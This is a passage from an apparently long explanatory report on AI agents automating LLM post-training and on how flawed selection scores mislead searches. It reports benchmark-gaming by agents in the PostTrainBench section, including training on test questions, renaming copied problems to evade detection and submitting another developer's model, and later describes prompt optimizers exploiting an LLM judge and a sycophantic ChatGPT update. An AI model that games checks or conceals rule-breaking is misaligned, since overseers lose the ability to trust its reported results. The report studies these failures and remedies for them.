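A new reward for open-ended chat is hard to check in this way. A developer can train a policy with each candidate, but then needs a judge model or a panel of people to decide which policy is better. In the DiscoPOP search, GPT-4 was the judge, and the loss it ranked first did worse than ordinary DPO on the next test.

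## Can AI agents run post-training from start to finish?

AI agents can train a small base model for one measurable task without human help, but the result usually performs worse than the version the model's makers released. On the main test of this ability, the best agent closed about a third of the gap between base models and their makers' released versions in March 2026, and the best system closed about 72% by late 2026. The tests provide much less evidence about RLHF, because the agents rely mostly on supervised fine-tuning and people still choose the score to aim for.

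### PostTrainBench: one GPU and ten hours

Anthropic's automated researchers looked for better methods within a problem that people had set up. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build the entire training pipeline. An agent here is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that lets the model run commands, edit files and search the web. Each agent gets a base model, a target benchmark, one H100 GPU and ten hours, but no starter code, training data or recommended settings.

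The agent can use any method, as long as it doesn't train on the test questions, alter the evaluation code or fine-tune a model other than the one supplied. An LLM judge checks each run for violations. If it finds one, the run gets the untrained model's score.

The team tested four base models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters (two Qwen3 models, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3) on seven benchmarks, giving 28 combinations. The table shows percentage scores averaged over the four models. The agent is Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, which was the best agent in the first round of tests.

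| Benchmark | Untrained | Untrained, with examples in the prompt | Trained by the agent | Makers' tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| BFCL (function calling) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
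| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

GPT-5-mini grades the writing and health answers, and programs check the rest. The weighted average is

$$\text{score}=\sum_i \hat w_i\,s_i,\qquad \hat w_i=\frac{1/(t_i-b_i)}{\sum_j 1/(t_j-b_j)}$$

where *s_i* is the agent's result on benchmark *i*, *b_i* the untrained models' and *t_i* that of the makers' tuned versions. With these weights, closing the whole gap on any one benchmark adds 6.2 points. A score of 23.2 therefore means that the agent closed 36% of the gap on an average benchmark.

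### What the agents achieved

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B at writing Python functions, starting from a score of zero. It found a public dataset of coding exercises, wrote a filter to remove test problems, and started training on about 203,000 examples. The job hit a time limit after nearly six hours, when it was only 38% done. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, replaced a missing configuration file, and measured a score of 28.7%. With 48 minutes left, it trained on 30,000 examples and reached 37.3%. An experienced engineer would have estimated the training time first, but the agent recovered from its mistake without help. The run cost $4.62 in language model calls, plus up to $30 in GPU time.

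Much of the agents' progress came from teaching the models to answer in the right format. GPQA is multiple choice, so guessing scores 25%, but the untrained models scored 8.5% because many of their answers were unreadable. A model that learned only to guess in a valid format would gain 3.7 points on the weighted average.

Showing the base models a few examples in the prompt, with no training, raised the average from 7.5% to 18.1%. Opus 4.6's entire lead over this approach came from function calling. On the other six benchmarks, the models it trained scored at most three points higher than the prompted base models, and on HumanEval they scored almost seven points lower.

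Scores also depended on the scaffold. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's Codex CLI and 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source alternative. Many agents also stopped hours before the deadline. In a test of shorter time limits, one hour was enough to reach about 10 to 12%, and Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours.

### Why a narrow target helps

The agents sometimes got better results than the models' developers on function calling, where a model reads a request and must produce a correctly written command for another program. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89%, while Google's tuned version scores 67%. An agent also raised SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84% for the version Hugging Face post-trained with tool use in mind.

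The agent has a simpler job than Google, whose developers must balance function calling against conversation, reasoning, coding, multilingual ability and safety. The agent can spend all ten hours on function calling, and PostTrainBench doesn't penalize it for damaging the model's other skills. Function calling suits this approach because the right answer has an exact form, which a model can learn by imitating examples. These results are useful to a team that needs a small model for one routine task, but they aren't evidence that an agent could build a general assistant.

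The 89% result also calls for some caution because GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on test questions from this same benchmark. Over 12 runs, it broke the rule against this with three of the four base models. The dataset's host labels the test questions as training data, which may explain the mistake. The 89% run presumably passed the judge's check, since it would otherwise have received the untrained model's score.

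In another example from Rank and colleagues, an agent beat the model's developer on GPQA, bringing Gemma-3-4B to 33%, compared with 31% for Google's version. With 448 questions, each score has a standard error of about two points, so the difference could easily be luck.

### Which training methods the agents chose

Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only the Claude agents used reinforcement learning, always GRPO after a first round of fine-tuning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used GRPO on 33% of its tasks and Opus 4.6 on 3%. Sonnet 4.6 also tried DPO once, on creative writing. In every GRPO run, the reward came from a program that checked whether the answer was correct, not from a learned reward model.

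The agents put their effort into data and settings. They often wrote several versions of a training script, sometimes ten, without changing the basic method. Staying with fine-tuning was reasonable because it is quick, has many examples online, and corrects the format errors that held the base models back.

The rules also discouraged RLHF. An agent couldn't fine-tune any model other than the one supplied, so it would have had to build a reward model from that small base model or download one. It couldn't use GPT-5-mini as a training judge either, because the rules allowed calls to OpenAI's models only for evaluation.

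As a result, the agents made almost none of the choices specific to RLHF. They did not have to collect comparisons, choose a reward model or set a KL penalty. They also started with a selection score that people had chosen. Creative writing is the benchmark closest to ordinary RLHF, since quality there is a matter of preference. No agent in the first round scored above about 10% on it, compared with 70% for the model makers' own versions.

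### How often the agents broke the rules

An audit of the agents added later in the study produced 23 flags across five agents. Opus 4.6, the top scorer, received 12 of the flags in 84 runs, including eight on HumanEval. The most common violation was training on test questions. Some agents loaded the questions directly, while others copied them into data they labelled as synthetic. In one case, Opus 4.6 renamed functions in copied problems, which made the copying harder to spot.

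Other violations followed long periods of failure. Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's tuned version of a model after its own attempts had produced garbage. GPT-5.1 Codex Max acknowledged early in a run that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's models to write training data, then did so more than four hours later. By then, the rule had probably dropped out of the model's context. This suggests enforcing such limits through access controls instead of relying on written instructions.

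Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. Opus 4.6 fits this pattern, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and was never flagged, and two of the weaker agents also cheated. The LLM judge can miss violations or flag runs that broke no rules. Some cases are ambiguous, such as the use of a public coding dataset that happens to contain problems derived from HumanEval.

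### Adding better tools and training

Several teams have since raised scores on the benchmark by changing the agent's tools or its training. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoTrainess*, turned human engineers' working habits into fixed procedures. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026) built ANDES, a tool that writes training data on request. *TrainExplorer* (2026) divides the work among several agents that plan, run and analyse experiments. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, instead trained the agent's language model to do post-training.

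| Addition | Language model running the agent | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTrainess | GPT-5.4 | 23.21% | 26.94% |
| AutoTrainess | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.13% | 19.58% |
| ANDES | GLM-4.7 | 7.48% | 33.39% |
| TrainExplorer | GLM-5.2 | 31.70% | 39.02% |
| RSI-Dojo | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.08% | 29.95% |

Agents without such additions have also improved. When Zhao and colleagues published ANDES, the best plain agent, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 28.56%. In the more recent public results listed in *TrainExplorer*, GPT-5.6 Sol leads the plain agents with 36.23%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 32.90% and Kimi K3 with 31.96%. That list omits Claude Fable 5, so the best score may be higher.

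Small differences between these scores are weak evidence that one agent is better than another. In the first round of tests, the same agent's overall score typically varied by about two points between runs, and the later teams used different hardware and scaffolds. TrainExplorer's 2.8-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore weaker evidence than its 7.3-point gain over the same model in Claude Code.

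**AutoTrainess** reduces the ways an agent can go wrong by requiring it to use one training library, test its data before training, and run the benchmark's real evaluation on each new model. After each evaluation, the agent reads 15 random answers and decides whether the main problem lies in the data, the training or the way the model produces its answers. It can use reinforcement learning only when recent results support it, and it has to specify the reward exactly.

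Yu and colleagues measured the contribution of each set of procedures by removing one set at a time in tests on Qwen3-4B. The full system scored 32.6%, and an agent with none of the procedures scored 26.7%. Removing only the training procedures lowered the score to 20.2%. Removing only the evaluation procedures, or only the logging and planning procedures, lowered it to about 24%. All three partial systems therefore scored below the agent with no procedures. This may be because the procedures depend on one another, but noise could account for some of the differences.

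**ANDES** searches for training data on the agent's behalf. The agent describes a skill to teach, and the tool returns examples along with a report on their weaknesses. To keep the examples varied, ANDES uses a tree of more than 1,000 scenarios, such as ways to prevent information leaks in cybersecurity. A language model rates how well each scenario fits the skill. ANDES then draws more often on topics that fit well, and adds new scenarios when a topic starts to run out.

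Other language models write the questions and answers, criticize and rewrite them, and look for batches that repeat the same reasoning. The agent uses their findings to discard repetitive examples and change its next request. GLM-4.7 had achieved almost nothing without the tool, so its gain of 26 points shows that a weak agent can do well once it has good data, but not that it became better at choosing training methods.

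**TrainExplorer** targets the agents' tendency to stick with their first idea. A planning agent searches a library of more than 300 papers for methods that suit the task, including reinforcement learning. Other agents then change either the data or the training, one component at a time, and compare the result with the version they changed. If an agent adds worked solutions and changes the training code in the same experiment, it can't tell which change helped.

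TrainExplorer switched its training objective or data source from one run to the next 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code using the same language model. In tests on Qwen3-1.7B, the full system scored 37.77%. Removing the literature search lowered the score to 32.51%, and allowing several changes at once lowered it to 34.22%.

TrainExplorer's results varied widely by task, which its average score doesn't show. It beat the model makers' versions on function calling and closed about 80% or more of the gap in school mathematics, science and coding. It closed about half of the gap in creative writing and a third in competition mathematics. The reported scores are probably somewhat inflated, because the system picks its final model using the same evaluation it reports.

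### Teaching a model to do post-training

**RSI-Dojo** is a collection of 281 practice tasks that Gao and colleagues built from research papers and an existing evaluation platform. Each task has a dataset and a program that measures success. Stronger models worked through the tasks, and the team then fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on records of 324 sessions that avoided known mistakes and produced a better model.

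Before this training, the Qwen agent completed at least one training run in only 15 of PostTrainBench's 28 combinations. Afterwards it did so in all 28, and it improved the base model in 26. Its performance depended heavily on how the team selected sessions. On a smaller version of the benchmark, where 0 means no improvement and 100 means matching the makers' versions, the agent scored 53 when the team selected sessions for both good practice and good results, 31 when they selected for good practice alone, and 26 when they selected for results alone. A session can reach a good result through a poor procedure, and an agent that copies that procedure may not get the same result.

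In the same study, fewer than half of each agent's training attempts improved on its earlier ones: 19% for GPT-5.4, 35% for the trained Qwen agent and 49% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. GPT-5.4 favoured many small experiments, often with a few hundred examples. It also tended not to change the setting that controls when a model stops writing, so the trained models' answers ran too long.

RSI-Dojo's selection rules favour tasks that are easy to score. Gao and colleagues dropped tasks if an LLM judge's verdicts varied a lot between repeated gradings, because the agent could not have learned much from them. The rules also removed most sessions on hard mathematics, which rarely produced a measurable gain. The trained agent was weak on competition mathematics and creative writing. An agent trained only where scores are reliable gets little practice at handling unreliable scores, a central difficulty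 in RLHF.

On open-ended tasks, some agents have trained the small model on a larger model's answers, which is easier than designing a reward. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did this in ten runs, six of them on creative writing or health advice. Claude Fable 5 did the same on those two benchmarks in official runs. PostTrainBench allows this if the larger model runs locally, but Gao and colleagues note that it may be a fairly simple way to raise a score. The small model inherits the results of the larger model's post-training, for which someone else has already made the difficult choices about the reward.

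### Tasks designed for reinforcement learning

Agents can do well on PostTrainBench without using reinforcement learning. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed *Agent^2 RL-Bench*, a set of six tasks that make reinforcement learning harder to avoid. The simplest tasks score answers by fixed rules. In the hardest, the policy acts in an environment, and the agent must collect records of those attempts and train on them while the policy keeps changing. The team tested five agent systems with six language models.

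The best result was on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. One agent fine-tuned the policy on examples, then used GRPO on the policy's own attempts in the simulation, raising the success score from 5.97 to 93.28. This is clear evidence that an agent can build a working reinforcement learning loop. ALFWorld suits the method well because the simulation reports whether each chore is done and the policy can make as many attempts as the computing budget allows.

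On DeepSearchQA, where a policy answers questions by searching for information, the agents improved the policy by only 2.75 points, which is within the noise of the evaluation. Results on interactive tasks also depended heavily on the language model behind the agent. With the same scaffold, changing the model moved the improvement from almost nothing to 78 points. Such large differences are hard to interpret when they come from single runs.

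*Agent^2 RL-Bench* (2026) was built to test reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning during interaction produced the best final model on only one task, ALFWorld. Supervised methods did best on the others. The revised version, from May, describes the benchmark's middle level as optimization against a judge, which is closer to RLHF than an answer check is. It concludes that stable reinforcement learning by agents "remains rare" under fixed budgets.

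One possible reason is that a reinforcement learning pipeline needs many steps to go right. If each of five steps had an 80% chance of success and failures were independent, all five would succeed 33% of the time. Agents can repair some of their own mistakes, as Opus 4.5 did when its training job ran out of time. That failure was easy to notice because the job stopped with an error. A reward model that favours the wrong answers is harder to notice because it produces no error message.

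## What goes wrong when the score used for choosing is flawed?

An automatic search keeps the candidate with the highest selection score, even if an error in the score put it ahead. If the errors are random, the winner looks better than it is but is usually still a sensible choice. If the score consistently favours something its designers don't want, a larger search can make the result worse, because it finds candidates that benefit more from the error.

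### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose a team tests 20 LLM judges that all agree with people exactly 70% of the time, using 200 labelled comparisons for each. The standard error of each measured score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{200}}\approx 3.2\ \text{points}$$

If 20 judges each agree with people 70% of the time and each is scored on 200 labels, the standard error of each score is about 3.2 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears to agree with people about 76% of the time, although it is no better than the other 19. With 2,000 labels per judge, the standard error falls to 1.0 point and the winner appears to reach about 72%. The number of candidates matters less than the number of labels. Testing 200 judges instead of 20, with 200 labels each, raises the winner's apparent score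 only from 76% to 79%.

Teams usually test every judge on the same items, which reduces the overstatement. A batch with many easy comparisons raises all the scores together, so it gives no judge an advantage. If the errors of every pair of judges have correlation ρ, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.5, it drops from 6 points to about 4.

This effect led to a public dispute over the voting site Chatbot Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private models there shortly before releasing Llama 4. A developer could test many versions and publish only the best score. To see how much luck could contribute, the team submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Several members of the team worked at Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard.

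The leaderboard's operators first answered that they publish a score only for the model a developer releases. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, objected that this didn't address the paper's point. The developer still decides which version to release after seeing all the scores.

Arena replied, correctly, that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so their scores did not really differ. But with margins that wide, selection can also inflate the best score. A margin of about 22 points either way implies a standard error of about 11, so the best of 27 identical models would look about 22 points too good. The size of the effect in practice is less certain. Singh and colleagues simulated a gain of roughly 50 points from testing 20 versions, but Arena objected that they had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of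 about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. If more than ten versions had been tested in parallel, it planned to mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

Fresh votes correct for luck because they played no part in the choice, but they don't correct for a version that wins by suiting Arena's voters instead of being more useful elsewhere. Singh and colleagues found some evidence of this. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena replied that Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge, so the result is weak evidence about human votes. It also argued that a good benchmark should help developers find their best models, but Arena does this only to the extent that its votes measure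 what the developer wants.

### How too much optimization lowers the true reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of what happens when a score has consistent errors. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of tests they needed, so they treated a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They used its preferences to train smaller proxy reward models, then optimized a policy against each proxy with PPO or best-of-*n* sampling. As optimization continued, the proxy reward kept rising, but the true reward rose and then fell.

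Two simple curves fit the true reward well. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. The gain in true reward is

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

where *a* determines the early gains and *b* determines how quickly the proxy's errors reduce them. To find the peak of the first curve, set its slope, *a* − 2*bd*, to zero:

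$$d^{*}=\frac{a}{2b},\qquad R^{*}=\frac{a^{2}}{4b}$$

With the invented values *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when *d* = 2. The KL divergence of best-of-*n* sampling is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so reaching the peak means picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking from 22,000 answers raises *d* to 3 and lowers the gain to 0.75, and at *d* = 4 the gain is zero.

One example in the paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, 0.23, and a true score of 0.48. Among 100 answers, the top-scoring one by proxy was a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a true score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, with a true score of 0.55, so results for single questions don't follow the average curve closely.

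Larger proxy reward models and more training comparisons gave better results. The KL penalty did not improve the true reward at a given distance from the starting policy. It only made the policy stop moving sooner, much like ending training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward. Omitting the separate reward model therefore doesn't prevent overoptimization. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent it either.

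Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined how far a policy can safely move given the amount of preference data. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence allowed. Moving further than about log *M* risks over-optimization, and each doubling of the data adds only about 0.7 to that limit. A search that switches to a reward model trained on less data should therefore also tighten the limit on drift. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers, so they have yet to confirm the rule for trained policies or human preferences.

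### When the search controls the safeguards

In a hand-tuned pipeline, the KL penalty, training length and choice of reward model all limit how far a policy can exploit its reward. An automated search can treat all three as settings to optimize.

Suppose that, in the earlier example, weaker penalties or longer runs produce policies at a greater distance *d* from the starting model, and the true gain is *d*(1 − 0.25*d*). The training reward rises roughly in proportion to *d*, as Gao and colleagues observed. The last column shows a selection score that shares half of the training reward's error, such as one from a judge that also prefers long answers, but less strongly.

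| Distance *d* | True gain | Training reward | Score sharing half the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 3 | 1.88 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 4 | 2.00 |
| 5 | −1.25 | 5 | 1.88 |

A search that ranks policies by training reward chooses the greatest distance available, and here ends up with a policy worse than the one it started from. The partly independent score peaks at *d* = 4, where the policy is no better than it was before training. Fixing the penalty by hand to keep *d* near 2 would have prevented both outcomes.

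The choice of reward model can go wrong in the same way. If the selection score favours long answers, the top-ranked policy will tend to be one trained with a reward model that also overvalues length. A larger pool of reward models makes it more likely that at least one shares the flaw.

Experiments support only part of this argument. They show that the true reward peaks and then falls, and that a KL penalty can act like early stopping. Applying these findings to the outer loop is an inference, since no published study appears to have let a search tune the penalty, training length and reward model against a flawed score and then measured the resulting loss in true reward. The DiscoPOP search for new losses comes close, but its winner's disappointing results may have been due to chance.

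A flawed score may do less damage when it is used only to choose the best of 20 configurations, because that is weak optimization, equivalent to a KL divergence of only about 2. However, each configuration starts a full training run that optimizes much harder against its own reward. A weak search can still do harm if it picks a configuration that lets the policy optimize that reward too far.

### A ChatGPT update that passed its tests

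In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the sycophantic update came about. The company trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals. This update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

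The standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small share of users who were given the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results and later called this decision "the wrong call".

The A/B tests were a poor check on the new reward because both depended on users' approval. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such tests. If people tend to approve of agreeable answers, the reward trains the model to be agreeable, and the model then scores better in the A/B test, however many users take part.

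People made this decision, but a program that selected models by those metrics would have made the same one, without taking the testers' doubts into account. OpenAI has since said it will let such doubts block a launch even when the metrics look good, and it has begun adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. OpenAI's explanation of the cause was an early assessment, and the company published no experiment that separated the effects of the individual changes.

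### Benchmark gains from random rewards

A bad reward can also score well on a trusted benchmark. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, separately with each of five rewards. The table shows how much each reward raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, from a baseline of 49.4%.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
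|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

A search that used this benchmark would rank the coin toss above the formatting reward. If the coin toss were the only candidate, its 21-point gain would look excellent. Rewarding correct answers added only about 8 points more than the coin toss did.

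Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must come from abilities the model already had. In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues trace the improvement to clipping, the cap on how far one update can move the policy. Random rewards should push each answer up and down equally often, but clipping tips the balance towards what the model already tended to do, such as writing Python code in its reasoning without running it. The share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%.

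At the start, 60.9% of answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of answers without it. If those rates had stayed the same, moving from 65% to 100% code would have raised accuracy by only 11.5 points. More frequent code can therefore explain at most about half of the gain, and the rest must have come from better answers within each group.

Memorized answers may be part of the explanation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that this kind of training makes Qwen2.5 models retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the Qwen2.5-Math developers acknowledged possible contamination from the MATH dataset. The results on AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the models' training data ended, fit this explanation. Correct rewards had a clear advantage on that test, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5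 points.

Shao and colleagues found that spurious rewards usually failed on Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. But Qwen models are not the only ones that can improve with such rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on prompts made of meaningless tokens. When a mathematics instruction accompanied the tokens, held-out accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. A gain on one model is therefore weak evidence of a reward's quality unless researchers also try a random reward on the same model.

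### High training reward, no better results

Training reward is the easiest selection score to get, because every run already produces it. It can be useless when the candidates train on different data. In *CircuitLens*, Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO 58 times on two Qwen2.5-Math models, using several ways of choosing the training problems. The correlation between training reward and later accuracy was −0.18 across the runs, and 0.03 when comparing the averages for seven ways of choosing problems.

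One set of problems produced an average training reward of 0.775, the highest of the seven, but on AIME 2024 the resulting models did slightly worse than models trained on random problems. Another set produced an average reward of only 0.265 but the best results on school mathematics and on Minerva, a set of undergraduate science questions. The full dataset had an even lower reward and mostly poor results, so choosing the set with the lowest reward would not work either.

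The likely reason is that training reward partly measures how easy the problems are. A search that changes the data can raise the reward by choosing problems the model can already solve, but GRPO training on those problems improves the model little. These experiments don't rule out that reward is informative when every candidate trains on the same problems. Many of the differences in accuracy were also only one to three points, and results varied considerably between runs.

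### A search that exploited its own evaluator

The clearest examples of a search exploiting its selection score come from prompt optimization with an LLM judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of such searches for contract analysis, legal compliance and code review.

In one case, the search was meant to improve a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. The optimizer replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder, and the judge stopped giving readable ratings, so the software filled in a 3 for each missing one. The human ratings were closer to 3 than to the 4s and 5s the original judge often gave, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the search selected the broken prompt.

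In another case, the judge favoured explanations that used certain standard phrases, so the optimizer instructed the agent to use them in every explanation. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding problems in contracts. In a third search, a data-processing bug had wrongly labelled a contract with missing tax clauses as compliant, so the optimizer deleted the correct tax rules from the agent's prompt.

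Chance and overfitting added to the problem. One judge prompt matched the reference ratings for 80% of the 15 code directories used to tune it, but for only 51.9% of all 54. If it still matched 12 of the original 15, it matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people rated the first 15 directories and a model rated the rest.

Wahi's remedy is to make the judge's verdict advisory. Even if the judge approves a prompt, fixed checks reject it if it stops producing the required format, changes too much at once or tells the agent to read files. The software hides some test cases from the optimizer and reports only the overall pass rate on them. It also includes cases that an agent could pass only by cheating, so a perfect score triggers an investigation. One such case exposed agents that had copied answers from cached files.

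In about 50 rounds of optimization, the checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. On the largest set of cases, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the visible cases and 10.5 points on the hidden ones. The similar gains are encouraging, but there were only 19 hidden cases, so the 10.5-point gain was just two cases. The report covers one engineer's systems, and most results come from single runs.

Hidden cases protect mainly against luck and memorization. If the same judge had scored the hidden cases, they would not have exposed the stock phrases, because the phrases would have worked on new cases too. Wahi acknowledges that no fixed rule can stop a judge from rejecting a valid explanation worded differently from the reference. A selection score with such a flaw needs a check from another source, such as a person.

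### When a flawed score still chooses well

Random errors make a search less efficient but rarely turn it in the wrong direction. Suppose the true quality of the candidates varies around an average μ with variance τ², and each measurement adds independent, normally distributed noise with variance *s*². A candidate with a measured score *m* then has an expected true quality of

$$\mu+\frac{\tau^{2}}{\tau^{2}+s^{2}}\,(m-\mu)$$

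If the 20 judges in the earlier example, with 200 labels each, vary in their true agreement with people around 70% with a standard deviation of three points, the winner appears to reach about 78% agreement and truly reaches about 74%. With 200 such judges, the winner appears to reach 82% and truly reaches about 76%. The larger search overstates the winner's agreement by about six points instead of four, but it also finds a better judge.

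Gao and colleagues used the same formula to argue that ordinary noise can't explain why their true reward eventually fell. The formula does not hold if rare errors are very large, for example when a software fault gives a broken prompt the top score.

Consistent errors can be harmless. A judge that gives every candidate five points too many still ranks them correctly. An error also does little damage if no candidate can exploit it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, reports that the kind of error generally matters more than how often it occurs. In one study, a Qwen model trained with the wrong reward on 40% of questions still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. In another, a checker that accepted wrong answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. Models also tolerate only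 so many random errors, and one Llama model collapsed when 30% of its rewards were wrong. Shang and colleagues showed that some reward errors even help.

A search can also tolerate a small exploitable flaw if most of its selection score is sound. In the example where the true gain is *d*(1 − 0.25*d*), a score that shares a fraction *w* of the training reward's error peaks at *d* = 2/(1 − *w*). At *w* = 0.2, the search chooses *d* = 2.5 and keeps 94% of the best possible gain, but at *w* = 0.5 it keeps none. Developers rarely know *w*, but they can lower it by using different data and different models for the reward and the selection score. They can also cap the drift in advance, so that the search can't choose a policy far past the peak even if the score is badly flawed.

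## How do a judge's errors reach the model it trains?

A judge's errors spread when they share a pattern the policy can learn. If a judge wrongly accepts one answer to one question, the policy may memorize that answer, but its other answers change little. If the judge rejects most right answers about one kind of subject, or accepts anything written in a certain way, the policy can turn the error into a general habit. Two studies from November 2026 traced these effects in training runs, and in both, average figures were a poor guide to the damage.

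### Errors about single answers

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used 814 training runs to find out what a policy learns from its grader. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 point if the grader accepted it and 0 if not. "I don't know" scored 0.5, so answering raised the expected score only when the policy was more likely right than wrong. In each run, they trained the policy on 750 questions and tested it on about 750 new ones.

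The graders included an answer key, five open judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters, the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, and artificial graders with planted errors. One artificial grader used a hash, an arbitrary fixed function of the text, to select which 35% of wrong answers to accept. After training, it accepted 83 to 85% of the policy's wrong answers to training questions, because the policy had memorized individual wrong answers that the grader would accept. On new questions, it accepted only 35 to 36% of the policy's wrong answers, the rate expected by chance.

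The table shows how much of an error's effect on the training questions also appeared on new ones.

| What the grader got wrong | Share of the effect that reached new questions |
|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers picked by a hash | 1% |
| Rejected right answers to a random half of each type of question | 3–4% |
| Accepted wrong answers that other judges reject | 9% |
| Accepted long wrong answers | 67% |
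| Rejected most right answers to certain types of question | 77–87% |

A grader's knowledge carried over to the policy as little as its isolated mistakes did. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with a simple rule, which was to sample 32 answers from the untrained policy and decline the questions on which the answers agreed least. On a 100-point scale, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule, and those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it. Yue and Vance also traced the effect question by question and found that the graders' knowledge corrected about one answer in a hundred. A reward can only reinforce answers the policy already gives, and the policy has no access to the grader when it answers a new question.

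Lenient judges still do some harm. Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions when trained with the Qwen judge at its default setting, compared with 11 when trained with the answer key. Making the judge stricter to reduce these errors can cause a larger problem.

### How a strict threshold removed a category

The judges in this study gave each answer a probability of being correct and accepted it if the probability exceeded a threshold. At the default threshold of 0.5, the Qwen judge accepted 70 to 80% of the untrained policies' answers. Reducing that share to about 35% required a threshold of roughly 0.98. At that threshold, the judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave the answer a 96% chance of being correct.

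Some of this cost is unavoidable. If a share ρ of the answers is right and the judge accepts a share *A* of all answers, the share of right answers it rejects is at least

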